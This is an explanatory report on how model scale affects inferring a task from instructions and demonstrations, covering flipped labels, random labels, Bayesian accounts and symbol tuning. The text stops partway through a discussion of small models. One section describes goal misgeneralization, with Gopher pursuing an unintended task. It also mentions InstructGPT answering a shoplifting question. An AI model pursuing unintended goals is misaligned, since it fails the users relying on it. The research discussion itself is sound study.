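# Model scale and inferring the intended task from instructions and demonstrations

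## What does inferring a task from a prompt involve?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The same model can translate, summarize, classify and write code, and it has no separate setting for selecting a task, so the person writing the prompt has to indicate the task there. The output is useful only if it fits the intended task, meaning the one that person wants done.

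A prompt for sorting film reviews might open with the instruction "Label each review by its sentiment." Two demonstrations follow, each an example input with its output. "A joy from start to finish" has the label "positive", and "Two hours I will never get back" has the label "negative". The prompt ends with a new review, "The cast is wonderful", and a blank for its label. A model could infer "positive" from the instruction, which names the task, or from the demonstrations, which pair praise with one label and complaint with the other. It could also do fairly well with almost no help from either, because the word "positive" often appears near praise in ordinary text. Researchers call this last source the semantic prior, which is what a model's earlier training leads it to expect about the meaning of words and labels before it reads any demonstrations.

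When all the cues in a prompt point to the same task, a correct answer reveals little about which cues the model used. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and Zhou (2023) separated the cues by, among other things, flipping the labels, so that glowing reviews were labeled "negative". Other prompts leave the task unclear. If every positive review in the demonstrations were about a comedy, the examples would fit a sentiment task and a genre task equally well. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) call this task ambiguity in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. They expect it to be common outside the laboratory, since everyday users don't polish their prompts as benchmark designers do.

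### Training and scale

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, developers set them by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Two further stages usually follow. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, each paired with a good response. In training on human feedback, people rate or compare responses, and developers adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. In-context learning does not change the parameters. The model does a task using the examples or instructions in its prompt, and it retains nothing from them once the prompt is gone.

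In this report, scale means the number of parameters in a model. Interest in how scale affects in-context learning goes back to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. According to The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, that paper observed that larger models made "increasingly efficient use of in-context information".

Testing such a claim requires models of known size, but outsiders do not know the sizes of the strongest current systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic model information, a category that includes size. Outside estimates are rough.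 Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, infers size from how many obscure facts a model can recall, with a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, obtains only lower bounds.

Recent evidence on scale therefore comes mostly from families of open models, each released by one developer in several sizes. The models in a family can differ in more than size. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 1-billion version on 2 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so a difference between the two could come from the data as easily as from the size. Small models may also learn directly from large ones. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes that a small Qwen3 model was tuned to imitate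 a much larger model in the same family. *Pythia* (2023) probably offers the cleanest comparison, because its models were all trained on the same data in the same order. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so the largest has about a fourteenth as many as GPT-3.

Comparing models by size is even less reliable across years. Li cites the finding that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. "Size" is also ambiguous now, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. Li found that the total parameter count predicts factual recall better than the active count does, but this may not hold for inferring a task from a prompt.

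### Goal misgeneralization

Interest in how models infer tasks comes partly from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure in which a system trained with correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal that also fitted the training. "Goal" here describes the system's behaviour; the system need not represent a goal internally or want anything. The first demonstrations, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), involved game-playing agents. One agent, rewarded in training for collecting a coin, could still get through its levels in a new situation but no longer went for the coin.

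The demonstrations in a prompt can fit a task other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When the next expression was "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model's reply was a question about the value of 6, even though the prompt also contained an instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known. Every demonstration had included a question, so all ten also fitted the rule "ask at least once, then answer".

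Larger pretrained models may do this less. A model trained on more text has presumably seen more of the tasks people set and more of the ways they describe them, so when examples fit both a sensible task and a silly one, it may favour the sensible one. Shah and colleagues list greater scale among the things that often improve robustness, but leave its effect on goal misgeneralization to future work. Tamkin and colleagues found that models came close to human accuracy on ambiguous tasks when they were both large and trained on human feedback, and that neither was enough alone. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), however, argues that if a system plans with a model of the world and a separate, biased model of what is rewarding, improving the world model makes matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong end.

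### The Bayesian account

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed an account of how models infer a task from a prompt, and much later work builds on it. In this account, pretraining rewards a model for inferring a hidden concept that runs through a document. For example, a short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts it better if it has recognized that the text is a biography. Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the model uses the same ability to identify what the examples share.

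Bayes' rule gives the form of the inference:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(prompt | task)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how probable the task was before the prompt. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable this prompt would be if that were the task. To predict an answer, the model averages the answers each task would give, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities.

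Suppose the film reviews can be labelled under only two tasks. Ordinary sentiment labelling has a prior of 0.99, and flipped labelling, which swaps "positive" and "negative", has a prior of 0.01. Suppose too that the model assumes a 5% labelling error rate, so an example with a flipped label has likelihood 0.05 under the ordinary task and 0.95 under the flipped one. Each flipped example multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped task by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds start at 1 to 99. One example raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 0.16. A second raises them to 361 to 99, or about 0.78, and a third raises the probability to nearly 0.99. After two examples, the model would label the next glowing review "negative" with probability 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.05, or about 0.75.

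Two examples are very few to overturn a word's ordinary meaning, and there is reason to think that real models give each example less than its full weight. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) multiply the number of examples by an efficiency coefficient, K, which they fit to each model's behaviour. If K is one fifth, each flipped example multiplies the odds by the fifth root of 19, about 1.8, and it takes eight examples to raise the probability of the flipped task above one half.

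This is easier to follow in logarithms, the form used in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). The log odds of a task equal its prior log odds plus the evidence so far. In the undiscounted example, they start at −4.6 and each demonstration adds 2.9. The probability barely moves while the sum is well below zero, rises steeply as the sum crosses zero, and then levels off, which is why a model can seem to ignore several examples and then switch abruptly. Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, so the fiftieth adds less than the fifth. On prompts that led an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to adopt various personas, their formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

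Suppose the larger of two models switches to the flipped labels sooner. In the formula, at least three things could explain the difference: the prior, the assumed error rate, and the weight given to evidence. The table varies one of these at a time.

| Setting | Flipped task after 2 examples | After 4 | After 8 | Examples needed to pass one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.01, error rate 5%, full weight | 0.78 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 2 |
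| Prior lowered to 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.93 | above 0.99 | 4 |
| Error rate raised to 30% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Each example given a fifth of its weight | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 8 |

These explanations imply different things about a model. A lower prior on odd tasks reflects knowledge of what people usually ask for. A high assumed error rate means the model treats the person who supplied the labels as unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through the equivalent case for numerical data, where a model that assumes more noise stays closer to its prior. A low weight on evidence may only reflect poor reading. An experiment that only counts examples until the answer changes cannot distinguish these explanations, but finer measurements could. The prior sets where the line of log odds begins, and the other two factors set its slope. A model that assumes 30% errors should also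 stay unsure of individual labels even once the task is beyond doubt.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat the instruction as one more piece of evidence, with its own likelihood under each task. If "Label each review by its sentiment" is ten times as probable from someone who wants ordinary labels as from someone who wants them swapped, inferring the flipped task takes three examples instead of two. An instruction that applies to the whole prompt counts only once, even if the writer copies it into every example, while each new demonstration adds evidence. On this account, a long enough run of consistent examples outweighs any fixed instruction.

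That conclusion has a severe limit, because a task with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the examples. The account therefore covers only task recognition, the use of demonstrations to identify a task already learned in pretraining, and not task learning, in which the model picks up a link between inputs and labels that pretraining never supplied. Xie and colleagues observed this limit in small models trained on artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. The models improved with more and longer examples but failed on prompts drawn from other concepts. Tong and colleagues point out that an instruction can cause the same problem. In Indian English "please revert" means "please reply", and a model that had only seen "revert" used to mean "undo" would rule out the right task at once. They address this by assuming that the model extends its scores smoothly to unfamiliar wordings,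 so that demonstrations can still lead the model to the right task. The fix works only for models that meet this assumption.

Xie and colleagues also found an early, rather weak hint that larger models do better. Transformers (the standard design for language models) with 12 and 16 layers reached the same pretraining loss, but the 16-layer model was right on 85% of prompts and the 12-layer model on 81%. The error margins overlap, and an older type of network, smaller than either, scored 96%.

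The Bayesian account describes real models very well in a controlled setting. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on numerical problems for which the exact Bayesian answer is computable, and the transformer reproduced it. Results with ordinary language models are mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown sequences of biased coin flips updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error came from bad priors. But a Bayesian's forecasts should not drift on average when it treats its own predictions as new data, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts experiments from 2024 in which language models broke this rule. The experimenters concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. The formula is best taken as a summary of behaviour, since no one writes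 a prior into the model. Training fixes the balance between prior and evidence, and *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) criticises the lack of any way to adjust it.

### The likely continuation and the wanted one

The formula ranks tasks by how probably they would have produced the prompt's text, and it doesn't include what the user wants. The predictor that Xie and colleagues analyze outputs the most likely continuation under the pretraining distribution, which is often what the user wants too. But suppose someone exports reviews from a spreadsheet with the two label names accidentally swapped. The most likely next label for a glowing review is then "negative", because the pattern is perfectly regular, but the user wants "positive". Another user might swap the labels on purpose, as a code, and the two prompts can be identical. For both users, the relevant probability is the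 chance that a person with a given aim, who might make mistakes, would have written that prompt. Only tests in which the pattern and the user's intention lead to different answers can show which of the two a model is tracking.

Shah and colleagues reproduce an example that shows the gap clearly. Given a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. This is a reasonable continuation, because lists of questions are common on the internet. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, answered the question with detailed advice on shoplifting. Both models had 175 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. InstructGPT's developers had meant it to be harmless as well as helpful, but the people rating its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness first,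 so Shah and colleagues could not settle whether its answer counts as goal misgeneralization.

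## Do the labels in the examples matter more to larger models?

If demonstrations work by showing which label goes with which input, wrong labels should hurt the model's performance, as they do when training an ordinary classifier. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, which makes about half the demonstrations wrong in a two-label task.

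The experiments used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Each model was run with two methods. In the direct method, the model scores each label given the input. In the channel method, it scores the input given each label, and the prediction is the label that makes the input most probable. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even labels that were all wrong often did little harm. With them, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, although it lost nearly 10 points in classification.

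Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. A model could apparently learn the kind of text, the set of allowed answers and the layout from the prompt, and get the link between input and label from pretraining. The Bayesian account predicts roughly this, since right and wrong labels in equal numbers cancel out and the answer then depends on the prior.

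Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that averaging had hidden some large effects. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. With the direct method, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, so getting half the labels wrong would lower it by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a hate speech dataset. It was shallowest on tasks where the model did little better than guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further. This weakens the earlier result somewhat, because Min and colleagues note that three of their models were close to guessing on many classification datasets when run with the direct method.

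Part of the effect comes from label frequency rather than from learning from pairs. In an imbalanced dataset, randomizing the labels also changes how often each label appears, and a model may favour the more common one. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in such datasets, the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

Yoo and colleagues tested five models from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters and found that sensitivity to wrong labels rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters, then levelled off. They had expected larger models to be less sensitive, because larger models have more prior knowledge to fall back on. The share of the demonstrations' benefit that is lost when the labels are random also rose and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising.

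### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two uses of demonstrations and measured how each changes with size. In pure task recognition, the prediction depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input:

p(label | new input, demonstration pairs) = p(label | new input, demonstration inputs, demonstration labels)

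Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not affect a model that only recognizes the task, but task learning depends on which label is paired with each input. Pan and colleagues ran the same datasets under three conditions to distinguish task recognition from task learning.

| Condition | Wording of the prompt | Labels in the demonstrations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLD | Natural | Correct | Recognition and learning together |
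| RANDOM | Natural | Drawn at random from the real labels | Recognition |
| ABSTRACT | No hint of the task | Numbers, letters or symbols, matched consistently to the classes | Learning |

The ABSTRACT condition used a new matching of labels to symbols for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative". The 16 datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. The models came from three families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's LLaMA (7 billion to 65 billion) and Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Each prompt contained up to 32 demonstrations.

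Accuracy in the RANDOM condition stayed about flat across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. In the ABSTRACT condition, small models scored about the same however many demonstrations they had, while large models improved with each increase. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with correct natural labels. LLaMA-65B's scores were also rising, but it still did worse with symbols than with correct natural labels. Scores rose more slowly with added demonstrations on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

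Pan and colleagues use this to explain why random labels had little effect in the earlier experiments. Most of those experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, a range in which GOLD and RANDOM are close. In larger models, GOLD rises but RANDOM does not, so the gap widens. This settles only part of the disagreement, and I think it is the smaller part.

Min and colleagues found that random labels in the examples hurt GPT-3's performance little, even at 175 billion parameters, though they tested it on only six datasets. Yoo and colleagues found large losses at 6 billion parameters, which did not grow at larger sizes. The choice of datasets and scoring method probably explains much of the difference.

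A model can also succeed in the ABSTRACT condition without learning a new category. If it notices that the demonstrations separate praise from complaint, it already has the categories and only has to find out which symbol stands for which. In a two-label task, that is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a model may be mapping the patterns in the prompt back to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an "advanced form" of recognition. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) does treat the two as separable, assigning them to different attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) and testing their independence by disabling each set. But even if task learning has its own heads, they may only attach new names to known categories rather than learn new ones.

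### Meaningless labels and invented categories

Wei and Zhou ran a similar comparison at the same time, with a larger top model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and code-trained Codex families, and Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, along with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The PaLM models provide the best evidence on scale because they share their training data and procedure and differ only in size. OpenAI never published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and Zhou assumed their order. The seven datasets covered film and financial sentiment, subjective versus objective sentences, question types, duplicate questions, textual entailment and hate speech. Each prompt used a minimal format, with "Input:" before the text and "Output:" before the label, and usually had 16 demonstrations per class. Wei and Zhou scored 100 test items per dataset.

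Larger models followed flipped labels more readily. When the labels were instead replaced with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On the entailment dataset, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B scored close to chance, while PaLM-540B scored well above it. On hate speech, the jump came at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and on several easier datasets even small models beat chance. Extra demonstrations also helped large models more than small ones.

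Two of their side experiments give evidence about what the larger models had learned. In one, the demonstrations came from one collection of film reviews and the test items from another. The smallest InstructGPT model fell from 80% to 54% or 44%, depending on the direction of the switch, while the largest of the four tested stayed within two points of its original 93%. The largest model's rule for "foo" and "bar" therefore seems to have been about sentiment rather than quirks of one dataset. In the other experiment, they changed the layout to name the task, for example with "Review:" and "Sentiment:". This barely affected the largest Codex model but hurt the smallest on all three datasets tested, perhaps because the familiar words led it to use its usual labels again.

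Instruction tuning helped too. With meaningless labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and nearly caught up with PaLM-62B. Results for the largest GPT-3 model conflict. Pan and colleagues found that it handled arbitrary labels as well as natural ones, but in Wei and Zhou's tests it often had the biggest drop in its family, for reasons they could not identify. The two groups used different datasets and prompts, so a model's apparent ability to learn labels depends a good deal on how researchers test it.

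The linear classification test gets closer to a category that models could not have learned in pretraining. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. A hidden rule labeled each list by whether a weighted sum of its numbers fell above or below a threshold. After 16 demonstrations of each label, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. With 100 test items, the standard error is about 5 points, so the smaller models may have learned nothing.

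It is much less clear that size made the difference. All three PaLM models managed the task with up to eight numbers per input, and the largest did no better than the smallest. PaLM could not be tested with 16 numbers because the prompts became too long. No model of either family beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier. Wei and Zhou conclude that size alone does not necessarily produce this ability, and that something else about the Codex models may have produced it. The evidence that scale helps is therefore stronger for putting new names on familiar categories than for learning unfamiliar ones.

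### Evidence from newer models

All of these models are now old, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found the same insensitivity to random labels in some cases and extreme sensitivity in others. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels in prompts for two models that take audio input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. The models followed the required answer format just as well with shuffled labels, and the results suggest that they used the demonstrations mostly to identify the format and the allowed answers.

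Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, also found that random labels did little harm, but that identical labels did severe harm. The experiments used six pretrained models without instruction tuning, ranging from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters. One task was to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or lower in every model. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still got 42% right when one of the eight labels was "dog", and 0% when none was. Labels drawn from five nonsense words had a similar effect. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

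Liu takes the nonsense-word result as evidence against the Bayesian account, arguing that a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. That seems too quick, since eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the next label will be nonsense too. The experiment does show that the set of labels can dominate the model's output even when the pairing of inputs and labels carries no information. Random-label tests usually miss this effect because they nearly always leave every real label somewhere in the prompt.

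Liu reports that the effect is stronger in larger models, but measures it by the gap between accuracy with balanced labels and accuracy with identical ones. Five of the six models scored 0% or 1% with identical labels. The gap was 86 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 53 for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 because the larger model did better with balanced labels. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model held up slightly better than the 1-billion-parameter version.

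The choice of demonstrations also matters. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, using the labelled examples most similar to each new text as demonstrations. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, this raised the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.55 to 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and from 0.70 to 0.81 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Randomly chosen demonstrations lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. On the two datasets with large gains, a simple program that copied the most common label among the similar examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement without a language model. So the labels supplied much of the answer, and changing them while keeping the texts the same redirected the models' predictions.

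The larger model gained less from demonstrations here because it started from a higher score. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) similarly reports that proprietary models gained less than open ones, and attributes this to the proprietary models' stronger priors. These results are compatible with larger models being more responsive to labels, since a model that already knows a task has little to gain from correct demonstrations but may still follow labels that indicate a different task.

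*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), one of the largest recent studies of in-context learning, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks. Examples include checking whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros and whether a list of moves leads through a maze. De Wynter used arbitrary symbols where possible to keep the models from relying on prior knowledge, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model with 0 to 100 demonstrations.

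Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than the 16 or 32 used in the earlier studies, and the differences between models shrank as demonstrations were added. In Wei and Zhou's experiments, extra demonstrations had helped larger models more. Both findings could be true if large models start to learn from fewer examples and smaller ones catch up later, but de Wynter's four models differ in much besides size. Accuracy also varied by task. Averaged over models, the best prompt reached 94% at spotting a fixed pattern in a string, about the maximum possible because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of items, but only 61% at recognizing a reversed string. Conventional classifiers beat the best of these averages on three of the five tasks for which de Wynter reports both, although they were trained on 2,000 examples.

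Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the demonstrations, and it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out steps before answering. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the formal definition of learning but is not robust, because models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt. In sharp contrast to Liu's result, GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as good when every demonstration had the negative label as when the labels were mixed, though it varied more. GPT-4o is probably larger than any model Liu tested, but it was also instruction-tuned, and most of de Wynter's prompts described the task, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of size.

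Other work with unfamiliar material reaches similar conclusions. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) randomly generated simple artificial languages and had language models predict the next symbol. Every model did worse than an n-gram model, which only counts how often each symbol follows a given short sequence. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used the whole Pythia family, including versions saved partway through training, so they could separate the effects of model size and amount of training data. They conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorizing the training text but does not amount to a general symbolic algorithm.

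De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning by default, and expects them to score higher on these tasks but still be brittle and uneven.

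## Do larger models follow labels that contradict their ordinary meaning?

Meaningless labels only remove the help a model gets from the meanings of words, whereas flipped labels make those meanings conflict with the demonstrations, so no answer agrees with both. Wei and Zhou tested flipped labels on every dataset except the question-type one, which has six classes instead of two. They increased the share of flipped demonstration labels from none to all. The labels are in effect random when half are flipped, and consistent but reversed when all are. The test items kept their original labels, so a model that adopts the flipped mapping scores badly.

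How badly it scores is informative. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its usual accuracy, say 90%. A model that can make nothing of the contradiction falls to guessing, which gives about 50% with two labels. To score well below 50%, a model has to tell praise from complaint and then consistently give the opposite label. Suppose it judges the sentiment correctly with probability a and follows the flipped mapping on a share f of the test items:

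accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

If a = 0.9, accuracy falls to 0.5 when f = 0.5 and to 0.1 when f = 1. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because a model that follows the flipped labels on half the items gets the same score as one that guesses.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was flipped. By the formula, it followed the flipped mapping on about 84% of the items. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. These averages cover about 600 test items, so chance variation is only about two points. Smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often never fell below the level expected from guessing. Wei and Zhou had some reason to expect the opposite, since larger models presumably learn stronger associations between words and their meanings. They concluded that the ability to override those associations emerges with scale.

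The GPT-3 family does not fit this conclusion well. Its models fell only to about 50%, including the one with 175 billion parameters, which is nearly three times the size of the middle PaLM model. Wei and Zhou count every GPT-3 model as "small" because the models all behaved alike. That makes the claim circular for this family, since the behaviour that size is supposed to explain also decides which models count as large. The claim therefore rests mainly on the three PaLM models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) later found the same trend in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, both with and without instruction tuning.

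### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Flan-PaLM's accuracy did not fall below chance at any size, even with every label flipped. It did better than PaLM with meaningless labels, so instruction tuning had not made it worse at learning from demonstrations in general. Wei and Zhou conclude that instruction tuning strengthened the use of word meanings more than the use of demonstrations. This is plausible, since the tuning data used natural labels and a model could usually do well by relying on what those labels ordinarily mean.

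This finding may not hold for instruction tuning in general. Text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions, and it adopted the flipped labels more fully than any PaLM model. Wei and Zhou did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 on this point because they could not establish that the tuning was the only difference between the two families.

If natural labels in the tuning data caused the problem, removing them should help. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets. They deleted the instructions and replaced each label with an arbitrary number, word or string of letters, so the model could identify the task only from the demonstrations. The training included no flipped labels.

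The test used datasets that neither round of tuning had included, with four demonstrations per class. In this test the answer key was also flipped, so a model that follows the flipped labels scores above 50%, not below it. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below chance at every size. Symbol tuning raised its average score by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on three datasets, but their average across all the datasets was not significantly better than chance.

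Wei and colleagues say that symbol tuning restored an ability that instruction tuning had removed, because the symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM models. But the symbol-tuned models did not do much better than guessing, so the original models cannot have either, although PaLM had reached the equivalent of 69% in the earlier experiments. The new test used different datasets and a quarter as many demonstrations, so PaLM's ability to override word meanings seems to have depended heavily on the conditions.

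After symbol tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost six to seven points on ordinary prompts with meaningful labels, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei and colleagues suggest that symbol tuning can make a small model lose some of its prior knowledge. Tuning the smallest model took little compute, about 16 minutes on 64 chips per thousand steps, and substantially raised its score on flipped labels without adding any parameters.

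Training on the swapped task also works. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model decides whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, a model given only demonstrations did very badly. A fine-tuned model did much better, especially when its training prompts also contained demonstrations.

### Can more examples overcome the prior?

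Wei and Zhou got their flipped-label results from prompts with 16 demonstrations per class, and recorded only which label the model chose. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the labels, at every number of demonstrations from zero to the most the prompt could hold. They used LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

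Kossen and colleagues found that, across models and tasks, models learned to predict flipped labels significantly better than guessing. They say this contradicts Wei and Zhou's claim that small models do not change their predictions in response to flipped labels. But the models remained much less certain about flipped labels than about normal ones. As demonstrations were added, this uncertainty levelled off instead of shrinking towards that for normal labels. Kossen and colleagues infer that what a model learns about labels in pretraining has an effect that demonstrations cannot remove.

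Increasing model size did not reliably narrow the gap between a model's confidence in flipped labels and its confidence in normal ones. The study measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On film review sentences, the gap in entropy between flipped and normal labels was 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, 0.48 for the 13-billion model and 0.17 for the 70-billion model. On news topics, however, the gap grew with model size, from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00.

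A gap in confidence is also weaker evidence of a permanent prior than it may seem. In the Bayesian account, a model that assumes many labeling errors would show such a gap even after converging on the flipped mapping.

Two other experiments by Kossen and colleagues show how much of the difficulty comes from the labels' ordinary meanings. With "A" and "B" as labels, the models learned faster than with flipped labels but slower than with normal ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class. In the other experiment, the models had to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that could not have appeared in their pretraining data. Every model except the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Falcon did better than chance, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with size.

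The order of the demonstrations also mattered. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, with the normal ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The models favoured whichever mapping came last, whereas a learner that weighed all examples equally would make the same predictions in every order. Kossen and colleagues therefore warn that prompts meant to align a model's behaviour may not override what the model learned in pretraining, and that a user's later input could easily override the prompt.

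Agarwal and colleagues tested much longer prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Liu cites their results as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites the same results as showing that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. Both interpretations could be right if smaller models need more examples than larger ones.

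Bigelow and colleagues adopted the flipped-label task from that work. Their prompts contained sentences from financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" each taking on the meaning of another. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed substantially more examples to adopt these labels than to adopt the personas in their other experiments. Their Bayesian formula again predicted the model's behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. In that formula, enough examples always override the labels' ordinary meanings, whereas Kossen and colleagues' plateau implies that they don't. Very slow growth would be hard to tell from a true plateau within the length of one prompt.

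Bigelow and colleagues also repeated the persona experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It adopted the persona after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. This supports the idea that larger models need fewer demonstrations to change their behavior, although adopting a persona does not require a model to treat a word as meaning its opposite.

### Conflicting reports about small models

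Two papers from 2025 appear to disagree about whether small models can follow flipped labels at all. Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight demonstrations per prompt. He reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that demonstrations cannot change how models of this size interpret label words.

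The override rate had to be zero because Krishna Kumar counts a prediction as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ. Even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly, calling every positive review negative and every negative review positive, would have an override rate of zero.

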